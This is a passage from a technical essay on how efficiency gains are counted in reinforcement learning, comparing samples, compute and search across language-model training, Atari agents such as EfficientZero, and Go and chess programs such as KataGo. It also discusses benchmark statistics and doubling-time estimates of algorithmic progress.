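The share of resources that goes to generating answers also depends on whether we count machines, busy time or energy. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, 20 machines generated answers and eight trained on them, so generation used 71% of the machines. But the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for data, so the eight did the work of two. Counting only busy time, generation's share was 91%. (*Olmo 3* reports a ratio of generation to training of about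 five, but these figures give ten. The same calculation does match its ratio of 14 for the smaller model.) *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that generation used 87% of the energy in the larger model's last two stages of training.

### Three ways to spend less on generation

Gholipour and colleagues distinguish methods that reduce the compute per rollout from methods that need fewer rollouts. Of the 80 methods they compare, only 12 are reported to do both. A faster system may learn less from each rollout, so readers can't work out the total saving from a paper that reports only speed.

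One approach is to train on older rollouts again, as with a replay buffer, but this data is off-policy. Trainers correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current one gives it 0.3, the token gets a weight of 1.5. Large ratios can make training unstable, so systems usually cap them and limit the age of the data. Reanalyse has no equivalent here that takes little compute, since returning to an old prompt with the current model means generating a whole new answer.

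*SRT* uses old rollouts to write new ones faster. A model given the same prompt again often writes much the same text as before, and the paper reports that the overlap grows as answers accumulate. The system stores past answers in a tree and uses them to guess the next few tokens, which the model can check together in one pass. This saves GPU time on each answer but doesn't reduce the number of answers. It probably doesn't save arithmetic, because the model must evaluate even the guesses it rejects.

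Another approach is to skip prompts that teach nothing. If all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the model has written them for nothing. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of this with 16 answers is

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

That is almost zero at $p = 0.5$, but 19% at 0.9, 44% at 0.95 and 85% at 0.99. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested two filters. One removes such prompts from the update after the model has answered them, which saves no generation. The other permanently drops any prompt that the model has solved at least 90% of the time, which saves samples and compute on every later pass through the data. Both filters raised the level at which performance settled.

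*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) describes a finer version, which generates answers in rounds and gives more of them to prompts whose rewards vary. DAPO, another training recipe, can instead increase the amount of generation per batch, because it replaces uninformative prompts with new ones until the batch is full.

Generating answers during training saves only idle time. In a simple system, the trainer sits idle until the slowest answer is finished, and then the generating machines sit idle while the trainer runs. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a system that starts a new answer whenever another finishes and loads new weights into the generating machines mid-answer, so one answer can contain tokens from several versions of the model. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, so waiting for the longest answer in each batch could have wasted up to 54% of the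 computing capacity.

Khatri and colleagues compared this method, which *PipelineRL* (2025) introduced, with the more common practice of generating a large batch and then making several updates on it. Both methods reached a similar final performance, but PipelineRL used substantially fewer GPU-hours because its machines spent less time idle. A count of arithmetic operations might not show this gain, since it leaves out idle time. PipelineRL worked best when the trainer could get up to eight updates ahead of the generating machines.

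### ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues combined these and other choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, after experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For each recipe, they fitted the pass rate $R_C$ on held-out maths problems to the compute used, $C$, in GPU-hours:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute. At $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ the model has made half of its eventual gain, and a larger $B$ means a steeper rise. In one ablation, ScaleRL had a $B$ of 2.01, which fell to 1.77 with DAPO's loss function. If both versions had the same midpoint, ScaleRL would make 90% of its gain at 2.98 times $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ and the version with DAPO's loss at 3.46 times, which is 16% more compute.

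A multiple like that makes sense only if both recipes can reach the target. In an early comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so no amount of compute would get the less precise version to a target of 0.55. Yet removing the same change from the finished recipe made little difference to a model with 8 billion parameters. As with KataGo, an ablation's result depends on what else is in the recipe.

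The ranking of two methods can also reverse as compute grows. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to better results later, and so did using larger batches. Still, a curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched the next 50,000. A much larger model outperformed the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, but that comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model before reinforcement learning.

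These results come mainly from maths problems, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. The study's compute also includes repeated passes over one set of prompts, with new answers each time, so a count of distinct prompts would miss most of the growth in data.

### Self-play with invented problems

A language model can also invent its own prompts. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to propose small programming tasks and to solve them, with a Python interpreter checking the answers. If $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate on a proposed task, the proposer's reward is

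$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \bar{p} & \text{if } 0 < \bar{p} < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model therefore gets the highest reward for proposing tasks that it solves only occasionally, and none for those it always or never solves. This steers training towards informative prompts, much as Khatri and colleagues' filters do. But to estimate $\bar{p}$, the system has to generate several attempts at each task, which uses compute. Self-play of this kind reduces the need for human-written problems, but it would save compute only if its tasks were better than the ones people supply.

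### Which end resembles Go, and which Atari

In language-model training, as in Go, most of the compute used to produce data goes to running the network being trained, so each sample takes more compute as the network grows. When a model trains on each answer about once, halving the number of answers also halves the amount of training, so total compute falls by nearly half.

Fast robot simulators resemble Atari in how they use compute. A simulation step takes the same computation whatever the size of the agent's network, and most of the network's computation goes into learning, so taking fewer steps saves much compute only if the number of updates also falls.

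When language models operate ordinary software, the environment is slow too. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) describes training on desktop tasks in which some episodes last more than 40 minutes, partly because applications have to load and respond. The simulator term $e$ is then no longer negligible, and needing fewer episodes saves time on the desktop machines as well as on the GPUs.

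## Checking a claimed efficiency gain

An efficiency claim such as "fifty times less computation" compares what two systems needed to reach the same performance. The comparison fails if the older system was poorly tuned, if the count leaves out part of the work, or if the two systems did not reach the same performance. A reviewer can check most of this from the paper alone. Testing whether a gain holds at a larger budget or in another game usually takes new experiments.

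### Was the baseline tuned for the same budget?

Settings that work well for 200 million frames can work poorly for 400,000, as the retuned versions of Rainbow showed. Some papers also omit the most informative baseline, the new method without its new idea.

DrQ, which trains on slightly shifted images, is an example. It builds on the *dueling network*, a 2016 variant of DQN that estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. The DrQ paper reported a score 82% above van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow and 35% above Kielak's, but gave no result for a plain dueling network. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, trained one on Atari 100k with DrQ's own settings. Its median human-normalised score was 0.230, and Korkmaz puts DrQ's gain over it at 11%. The gain is 16% with the median of 0.268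 that Ye and colleagues list for DrQ. The dueling network also scored 15% higher than a later rerun of DrQ.

Ye and colleagues compared EfficientZero with a MuZero baseline run with the same settings. MuZero's median was 0.227, no better than the dueling network's, although its mean was higher (0.562 against 0.292). Other settings might have suited MuZero better, so the nearly fivefold gap between EfficientZero's median and MuZero's may overstate what the new components contributed.

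Korkmaz's own comparison has a similar weakness. C51, an agent that predicts a whole distribution of returns, also ran with DrQ's settings and reached a median of only 0.094. Kielak's Rainbow also predicts a distribution, but it reached 0.204 with settings chosen for the small budget.

### Which resource does the claim count?

EfficientZero's factor of 500 is a ratio of video frames, so it leaves out the repeated searches that made up over 99.9% of the agent's playouts. KataGo's count of network evaluations includes self-play but not training or test matches. Either count is acceptable if the claim specifies which resource was counted.

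Published totals rarely include the trial runs that a team needed to find its settings. Braun notes that his $43.20 covers only the final chess run, not development experiments or evaluation. The campaign before it, one of five he plots, lasted three days and would have cost about $52 on the same machine at $0.72 an hour. Wu made ten ablation runs of about two days each. If each used as much GPU time as the first two days of KataGo's main run, all ten together used about 70% as much as the main run's self-play.

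*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) reports using about 500 GPU-hours to train about 200 AlphaZero-style networks and another 100 GPU-hours to evaluate them. The networks play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A single run of the best recipe reaches near-perfect play on a 9 × 9 board in under three hours, so the whole study used at least 200 times as much computation as that run.

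Someone who repeats a recipe needs compute only for the final run, so leaving out the trials is reasonable if they are left out of both totals. The totals for AlphaZero and ELF also cover only their main runs, so Wu's comparison is even-handed in this respect.

### Are there enough training runs?

Two training runs of the same agent can end with very different scores, because the starting weights and exploratory moves are random. Most papers on Atari 100k report three or five runs per game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five agents 100 times on each of the 26 games. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 and recalculated the median each time.

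The medians varied widely from set to set, and several published ones were far too high or too low. Kielak's Rainbow had a higher published median than van Hasselt and colleagues' Rainbow, but van Hasselt's may be the better agent. Agarwal and colleagues also compared SPR with a copy of SPR whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With the median, it took 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement.

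The median of 26 games depends directly on only two of them, the 13th and 14th when ranked by normalized score. If EfficientZero had played no better than at random in all 12 games where it trailed the human tester, its median would still be 1.090. But changing a few scores near the middle can move the median a lot. Ye and colleagues also published scores from a second test of the full agent on eight games. It scored 6,219 in Asterix instead of 25,558, and 10,238 in Up'n Down instead of 17,264. Replacing the main table's scores for all eight games with these lowers the median from 1.090 to 0.80. Chance may not explain the whole drop, because the agents in the second test may have stopped at 100,000 updates instead of 120,000.

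Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which BBF's designers also prefer. With five runs on each of 26 games, it averages the middle 65 of the 130 scores. When the eight scores change, the interquartile mean of EfficientZero's game averages falls 15%, from 1.05 to 0.89, while the median falls 26%.

They also recommend giving a range instead of a single figure, which they calculate with a *stratified bootstrap*:

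1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study made, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of all the scores drawn.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

This method works well with about ten or more runs, but with three it gives too narrow a range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses this method to report its results from testing agents on modified Atari games.

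Other kinds of interval can lead to very different conclusions. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), one method needed 30 runs to distinguish DQN from a rival on a simple task, while a method with weaker assumptions needed as many as 1,000. The paper also warns that a standard error can be much narrower than a 95% interval. Korkmaz's margins are standard errors, so the dueling network's 0.230 ± 0.006 looks more precise than it is.

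A reader who wants to know whether agent $X$ really improves on agent $Y$ can also use the probability that it wins on a randomly chosen task. With $M$ tasks, and $X_m$ and $Y_m$ the scores of single runs on task $m$,

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(X_m > Y_m)$$

On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues found that some published improvements had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the method they claimed to improve on. For one agent, UCB-DrAC, the chance was 40% to 50%.

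More runs do not help if two papers score their runs differently. The usual score is an average from the end of training, but the paper on the CURL agent used a method based on the best score reached. Van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow scored far above CURL by that method, although its published median was lower than CURL's.

A small error in the score can mean a large error in the estimated number of samples. In the 2021 Reanalyse experiments, raising the data from 200 million to 2 billion frames lifted the median score from 1,006% to 1,332%. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the data in that range, a 10% error in the lower score is equivalent to a factor of two in frames. Supporting a claim of "twice as efficient" in that range would therefore require a median with an error well below 10%.

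### Equal playouts, equal time or equal arithmetic?

A board-game rating means little unless you know how much search the program used per move. Braun's final chess network rates 1,658 Elo when it plays its top-ranked move without search, and 3,251 with 100,000 playouts per move.

Wu's three matches between KataGo and ELF all ran on one V100 GPU, with ELF using its own search program:

| Condition | KataGo | ELF | KataGo's wins out of 400 | Elo lead |
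|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal playouts | 1,600 playouts, one at a time | 1,600 playouts, one at a time | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| Equal time | 9 seconds, batches of up to 16 | 16,000 playouts in 9 seconds, batches of 16 | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| Equal time, faster ELF | 7.5 seconds | 7.5 seconds, batches of 32 | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

Both networks had 20 blocks of 256 channels, so giving them the same number of playouts also gave them roughly the same amount of computation. The differences between KataGo's three leads are small enough to be due to chance.

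The margins of error in the ratings are also narrow enough for a claim of a fiftyfold gain. Between day 7.5 and day 19 of KataGo's run, its cumulative self-play compute grew about 3.6-fold and its rating rose by 405 points, or roughly 220 points per doubling of compute. At that rate, an error of 36 points changes the estimate of the compute needed by about 12%.

The choice of condition matters much more when the networks differ in size. Braun trained a small chess network to imitate one 13 times larger, then compared the two under different allowances:

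| What the two networks had in common | Playouts for the small network | Playouts for the large one | Small network's rating relative to the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playouts | 64 | 64 | −291 |
| Measured time | 186 | 64 | −166 |
| Network arithmetic | 850 | 64 | about equal |

The small network does about a thirteenth of the arithmetic per playout, but it ran only about three times as many playouts in the same time. The two networks would look equally good if compared by arithmetic alone, but the small one would be clearly weaker on that machine given the same time.

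Equal-time comparisons have a problem too, because a program can gain speed by searching less carefully. When it evaluates several positions from one tree in a batch, it chooses each one without knowing the results of the others. In Braun's tests at 1,000 playouts a move, batches of 16 made matches about 11 times shorter and lowered the rating by 45 points, which was within the margin of error. At 100 playouts a move, they lowered it by about 235 points. ELF's larger batches in the third match may therefore have weakened its play somewhat.

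### Trading training for search

A program can reach a given rating with less training if it searches longer during play. Jones measured this trade-off in Hex. He trained networks ranging from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He saved 2,800 versions during training, made them play one another, and rated them on a scale where perfect play is 0 Elo.

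On the rising part of the curve, the best rating for a given amount of training compute $C$, in arithmetic operations, on a board of width $b$ was about

$$\text{Elo} = 510 \log_{10} C - 430\,b - 4400$$

Ten times the compute adds about 500 points, and doubling it adds about 150, enough to win roughly two games in three. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

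All these ratings used a search of 64 positions per move, as in training. Jones also varied the search from one position to 512 on the 9 × 9 board. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player could cut its search compute about fifteenfold and keep the same rating, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, doubling the training compute is worth about 2.3 times the search compute. If a new program reaches an old one's rating with half the training compute but uses 2.3 times the search compute in the test games, its training method may be no better.

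Whether the extra training pays depends on how much the program will play. Let $T$ be the training compute and $P$ all the compute that the program will spend on search during its use. Ten times the training is worthwhile if

$$10T + \frac{P}{15} < T + P$$

which holds when $P$ is more than about 9.6 times $T$. A program that plays a few matches should search longer, and one that serves thousands of users should train longer.

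These figures come from small Hex boards, and the gain from more search differs elsewhere. Together, the two Hex results imply about 130 points for each doubling of search. In chess, Braun measured about 80 points per doubling at a few hundred playouts, and only about 40 between 10,000 and 100,000 playouts.

### Does the ranking hold at larger budgets?

Korkmaz argues that an agent's rank with plentiful data says nothing about its rank with little, and supports this with a proof and an experiment. The proof concerns *regret*, the total reward that a learner misses over $K$ episodes by not following the best policy from the start. It applies to learners that estimate values as a weighted sum of $d$ features. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the length of an episode, the lowest regret that such a learner can guarantee is

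$$\text{regret}(K) \approx d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\; I K$$

where $I$ measures the error that remains even with the best possible weights. The first term is the price of learning $d$ weights, and it dominates early on. The second is the price of a poor fit, and it dominates in the end. Two invented learners show the effect:

| Episodes | 100 features, $I$ = 0.001 | 25 features, $I$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
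| 10,000 | 10,100 | 3,500 |
| 1 million | 110,000 | 125,000 |
| 10 million | 416,000 | 1,079,000 |

The smaller learner has lower regret until about 690,000 episodes, after which the larger one does. Korkmaz proves that such reversals can happen, but not that they will happen in a given case or at what budget. The proof uses specially constructed worst-case environments and does not cover neural networks, and its low-data half applies only to runs of at least about $d^2$ episodes. The theorem does not establish the stronger claim that one regime carries no information about the other.

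In the experiment, Korkmaz trained seven agents related to DQN on both budgets. Agents that predict a distribution of returns, such as C51, QR-DQN and IQN, do best with 200 million frames. On Atari 100k the results were:

| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling network | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
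| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

The dueling network has clearly the highest median and 20th percentile, but only the third-highest mean. The table therefore supports the modest conclusion that an algorithm's success with 200 million frames is a poor reason to choose it as a baseline at 400,000. Korkmaz did not rerun EfficientZero, whose median is nearly five times the dueling network's.

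### Does the gain carry over to another game?

A method can look general because its designers tested it where it works. Korkmaz points out that Kaiser and colleagues built Atari 100k from games in which either SimPLe or Rainbow did well. Wu reported KataGo's general techniques only in Go, and Braun has since tried most of them in chess:

| KataGo technique | In Braun's final program? | Evidence from chess |
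|---|---|---|
| Long and short searches at random | no | short searches took 42.9% of all search work |
| Forced playouts and pruned targets | yes, with $k$ = 1.5 instead of 2 | no separate test |
| Global pooling | yes, in every second block | learning seemed faster, with no clear gain in final strength |
| Extra policy target for the next move | yes, with the same weight of 0.15 | no long separate test |
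| More training on positions where search changed the network's mind (a later addition to KataGo) | yes, for 70% of training draws | no separate test |
| Growing networks | yes, for one enlargement | the first enlargement worked repeatedly, the second gave no clear gain |

Playout cap randomisation was the clearest failure. Braun gave a quarter of moves 600 playouts and the rest 150. For the same total number of playouts, this produces about 2.3 times as many game results as 600 on every move, but only 57% as many policy targets. KataGo benefited from this in Go, where games are long and each yields a single result. Chess games are shorter (about 104 moves in Braun's run, counting both sides), and his network was already learning to predict results well, so extra results helped less.

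The method also used the GPUs poorly. Once the short searches in a group of 512 games had finished, only about 128 games were still searching, and they filled 86 of the 320 places in a batch. Braun has shown why the method did not suit his system, but he does not report a match between programs trained with and without it, so he has not shown how many Elo points it would have lost.

KataGo switches to a larger network once that network's average loss has caught up with the smaller one's. When Braun used training loss this way, his program promoted a network about 270 Elo weaker than the one it replaced. The new network had trained longer on the same stored games, so it fitted them better without playing better. Braun now requires a new network to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches.

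Reducing search in endings, as KataGo does in lost games, also caused a problem for Braun. An earlier version of his program used smaller searches late in long games and left those positions out of its main training data. The network then learned too little about finishing won games, and 27% to 32% of games reached the length limit. The problem went away after Braun restored the full searches and made several other changes.

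Most of Braun's comparisons used one training run or a short continuation, so a change he kept in his program is not necessarily proven to help in chess. He considered tuning his settings on 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 Go, but decided the results would probably not transfer.

The broad relation between compute and strength seems to carry over between games better than individual techniques do. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports a pattern in Connect Four and Pentago similar to Jones's in Hex, with similar exponents in the two games. Such laws let a designer choose the best network size for a compute budget in advance, as *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes. They do not predict whether a particular change to the search or the targets will help.

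### Is the human comparison fair?

The human testers' two hours of practice match the budget of Atari 100k, but people already know a lot before they start. In Freeway, anyone can see a chicken, a road and cars, and guess that the chicken should cross without being hit. EfficientZero starts with random weights and has to learn from the score alone that any of these things matter. The two hours therefore leave out a person's years of experience with objects, pictures and other games.

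Some differences favour the agent. The emulator pauses while the agent searches, so the agent never has to react in real time, and it can choose a new action 15 times a second without tiring. Its designers also chose its network, learning rate and other settings before the two hours began.

The comparison also depends on how well the human tester played, because "above human level" on this benchmark means above one set of recorded scores. EfficientZero's 1,281 points in Ms. Pac-Man are 15% of the way from random play to the usual tester's score, but only about 6% of the way to the tester's score in Kielak's tables.

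Comparisons with a lifetime of play have the same problem on a larger scale. Ye and colleagues calculate that a professional who plays five games a day would need 11,500 years to play AlphaZero's 21 million games. This count leaves out what a professional learns from teachers, books and other people's games.

To measure learning speed alone, an experimenter could redraw the games so that people recognise nothing in them, then record how long new players take to learn them. Without such a test, one can fairly claim that the agent matched the tester's score after a similar amount of play, but not that it learns as quickly as a person.

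### EfficientZero's 500-fold claim, checked

Ye and colleagues claim that EfficientZero comes close to DQN's performance with 500 times less data.

| Check | Finding | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | DQN dates from 2015 and had 200 million frames, perhaps more than it needed | The true ratio for DQN may be below 500, and newer agents did far better with 200 million frames |
| Resource | Frames only; the count omits about 18 billion playouts and all trial runs | It is a claim about samples, not compute |
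| Training runs | Three per game; the "32 seeds" in the caption appear to be test games | The median is 1.09 or 0.80, depending on which scores of the full agent go into it |
| Equal play conditions | In test games EfficientZero searches with 50 playouts a move, while DQN evaluates its network once | Some of the score may come from search during play |
| Larger budgets | By Ye and colleagues' account, the value prefix helps mainly early in training and the off-policy correction is unnecessary with plentiful data | The lead over MuZero should shrink as data grows |
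| Other tasks | On three simulated control tasks, EfficientZero scored 813 to 952 out of 1,000 and MuZero 219 to 542, over ten runs | The gain over MuZero is not limited to Atari, though the tasks are simple |
| Human comparison | Similar playing time, very different prior knowledge | It does not affect the ratio to DQN, only the claim of superhuman play |

The budgets differ by a factor of 500, but the performances may not be equal. EfficientZero's mean is below DQN's, and with the second set of scores its median would be too. More runs per game would settle this, and each run takes about 28 GPU-hours.

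## Counting the gains as algorithmic progress

Better methods let a system reach a given result with less computation. Researchers who study the pace of AI call this *algorithmic progress*, to separate it from progress that comes from more or faster chips. They usually express it as a doubling time. If the resource needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of $F$ in $T$ months, efficiency doubles every

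$$\frac{T}{\log_2 F}$$

months. It is easy to put KataGo's or EfficientZero's gain into this formula, but the answer depends on which resource $F$ counts and which two dates $T$ lies between.

### Compute needed for a fixed result

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, set the standard measure. They took the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as a fixed target and counted the arithmetic operations that later networks needed to reach it:

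$$\text{operations} = \text{operations per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

AlexNet took 90 epochs, or passes through the 1.28 million training pictures, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four, with about half the arithmetic per picture. Total training compute fell by a factor of 44, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would have made hardware 11 times more efficient. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a post on the same study, compares the result to inflation because a unit of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, so compute totals from different years need adjusting before they can be compared.

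The study also estimates gains for two games. In Go, AlphaZero's full training run took about 4.4 times fewer operations than AlphaGo Zero's, and AlphaZero had matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 updates. The gain is therefore $4.4 \times 700/390$, or about 8. Hernandez and Brown put the two systems about a year apart, which gives a doubling time of four months. In Dota 2, a team battle game, OpenAI retrained its program OpenAI Five from scratch and reached the original's skill with a fifth of the compute. The paper puts the two versions two months apart, which gives a doubling time of 25 days. OpenAI's post gives the gap as three months, which would make the doubling time nearly 40 days.

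These rates are weak evidence of a trend. Each comes mainly from one research group and a single pair of systems, as Hernandez and Brown point out. In Dota 2, the original run needed some of its compute because the game changed about every two weeks during ten months of training, while the second run trained only on the final version. The rate for Go depends on which dates are used. AlphaZero's preprint appeared in December 2017, two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, and with that gap the same factor of 8 would mean a doubling every three weeks.

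The image-recognition figure is more robust, but it also depends on training details. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the updates at each stage of training, and this often raised the measured efficiency of later networks two- to fourfold. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 epochs. If its designers had stopped training then, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

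Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress, mainly because it can start measuring only once some system has reached the target performance. They suggest that a scaled-up DQN could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to reach the same level at Go. Nobody ran that experiment, so a trend that starts with AlphaGo leaves out whatever compute AlphaGo itself saved.

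### Samples needed for a fixed score

Dorner applied the same idea to samples. He collected training curves from published papers and read off how many frames each agent needed to reach a fixed score. For each paper's date, he noted the fewest frames any agent had needed so far, then fitted an exponential curve to these minimums. A paper that didn't lower the minimum still added a point, so long periods without progress reduced the estimated rate of improvement.

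For Atari, he used the median human-normalised score over 57 games and took the final scores of four older agents as targets. The table shows the doubling times, in months, from his main method and two alternatives:

| Target score | Main method | Record-setting papers only | Continuous time, to August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
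| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |

The headline range of 10 to 18 months comes from the main method. The choice of method matters fairly little for the three lower targets. But for C51, the record changed only once in three years, so the estimate ranges from five weeks to three and a half years depending on how the fit treats the time without a new record.

For simulated robots that receive exact measurements, doubling times ranged from 5 months (a humanoid reaching a high score) to 24 months (a one-legged hopper reaching a low one) and averaged 11. For robots that learn from camera images, they ranged from 4 to 9 months and averaged 5. The camera figures are the least reliable, because the benchmark dates only from 2018 and its first agent was weak. Dorner notes that if the trend for one walking task continued, an agent would learn it from a single sample within six and a half years. That is almost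 certainly impossible, so the trend has to end well before then.

Dorner could not retune the older agents for small budgets, so some of the measured progress may come from researchers caring more about sample efficiency. Training curves are also noisy and often stay below the final scores the papers report. This shortfall was second-largest for DQN, the earliest agent, so later progress may look faster than it was.

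Atari 100k results since 2021 cannot be added directly to Dorner's trend, because the benchmark compares scores after a fixed number of steps. EfficientZero V2 scored higher than EfficientZero after the same 100,000 steps, but placing it on the trend would require knowing how many steps it took to pass DQN's score on the same set of games.

### Samples, compute or the whole curve

Counting samples makes the most sense when samples are scarce and compute is not. Robots are slow and fragile, and more computing power does not make a patient respond to treatment faster. OpenAI calls sample efficiency "key" when data is scarce. A sample count also does not depend on the hardware, and anyone can read it off a published curve. However, a team can reduce the count by using more computation, without any new idea.

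Counting total compute makes most sense when a computer generates the data. The count then includes the compute used both to generate samples and to learn from them, so a team cannot hide compute by moving it from one to the other. Total compute can also be compared across fields that have no common unit of data. But the number of arithmetic operations is only a proxy for what training costs. The operations needed to match ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, fell tenfold in about four years. In a public contest, the price of reaching that accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, according to Hernandez and Brown. Dorner notes that the drop is 88-fold if measured from a cheaper early entry. The drop in price also reflects cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

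The third option is to report the whole trade-off between data and compute. The earlier Cheetah Run figures show why this helps. The agent needed 544,000 steps and $1.51 \times 10^{16}$ operations at one update per step, and 392,000 steps and $3.28 \times 10^{16}$ operations at eight. A team that only raised the number of updates per step from one to eight could claim a 1.39-fold gain in sample efficiency, but it would have used more compute to save data without improving the method.

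Suppose a new method needs 392,000 steps and only $1.51 \times 10^{16}$ operations. It needs 1.39 times fewer steps with the same computation as before, or 2.2 times less computation with the same number of steps. Both figures correctly describe the same shift of the curve, so multiplying them gives a threefold gain that no user would get.

A full curve takes many training runs to produce and can't be reduced to one number for a trend line. If two curves cross, neither method is better at every budget. But a full curve is the only one of the three that distinguishes a better method from the old method with different settings.

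The choice can reverse the verdict on a system:

| New system and baseline | Change in samples | Change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo and ELF | at most 9 times fewer moves | about 50 times less in self-play |
| EfficientZero and DQN | 500 times fewer frames | unknown, possibly more |
| EfficientZero V2 and EfficientZero | none | about 3 times less (estimated) |
| PQN and Rainbow | 1.5 times more frames | about 48 times less elapsed time; operations not compared |
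| Rainbow at replay ratios of 8 and 0.25, in games like Pong | 10 to 20 times fewer steps | 1.5 to 3 times more (estimated) |

Anyone who counted only samples would record PQN as a step backwards and miss EfficientZero V2's saving altogether.

### Counting one gain twice

In fields that learn from a fixed dataset, data and compute need separate terms. A common formula for the error, or loss, of a language model is

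$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $E$ is the error that remains however large both become. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) likewise gives model size and data their own exponents. People wrote most of the text, so a laboratory that runs out of it cannot get more just by running its chips for longer. A method that needs half the text therefore relaxes a limit that a compute total does not show.

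Self-play has no such outside supply. The program makes each position by running its own network, and the total cost $C$ already includes that work. If $c = C/S$ is the full compute per sample, then

$$\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} = \frac{S_{\text{old}}}{S_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{c_{\text{old}}}{c_{\text{new}}}$$

The sample gain is one factor in the compute gain. In the earlier example of MuZero's board games, a tenfold cut in self-play reduced total compute by a factor of 8.8. An analyst who treats "10 times in data" and "8.8 times in compute" as separate improvements and multiplies them gets 88, which is ten times too high.

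The same mistake is possible with KataGo. Its 50-fold saving in compute already includes the 9-fold saving in moves, so multiplying the two would count the saving in moves twice. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) credits KataGo's changes with improving sample and compute efficiency by "several orders of magnitude" over earlier work such as ELF. Wu's figures support less than two orders of magnitude in compute and less than one in moves.

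Hernandez and Brown split their image-recognition gains in the way the formula suggests:

| Network | Fewer epochs | Less compute per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch took 2.6 times as much compute, so the net saving in compute was only about fourfold. Hernandez and Brown call the saving in epochs "data efficiency", although GoogLeNet still trained on the same 1.28 million images and only made fewer passes over them. The closest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a lower replay ratio with the same number of environment steps.

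Counting samples separately from compute is justified when collecting them requires other resources too. For a robot, an analyst can price an hour of operation and an hour of GPU time, then add the total cost of each. Fewer hours of operation reduce the robot cost, and any change in the GPU time used for training is included in the GPU cost.

### EfficientZero and DQN as a rate

DQN's results on the Atari benchmark date from February 2015, and EfficientZero's paper from November 2021, 81 months later. A 500-fold cut in frames is about nine doublings, so sample efficiency doubled every nine months. That is slightly faster than Dorner's 11 months for the same target, although EfficientZero's figure covers 26 games and his covers 57. The exact size of the cut has little effect on the doubling time. If DQN had reached its final level after half its frames, the cut would be 250-fold and the doubling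 time ten months.

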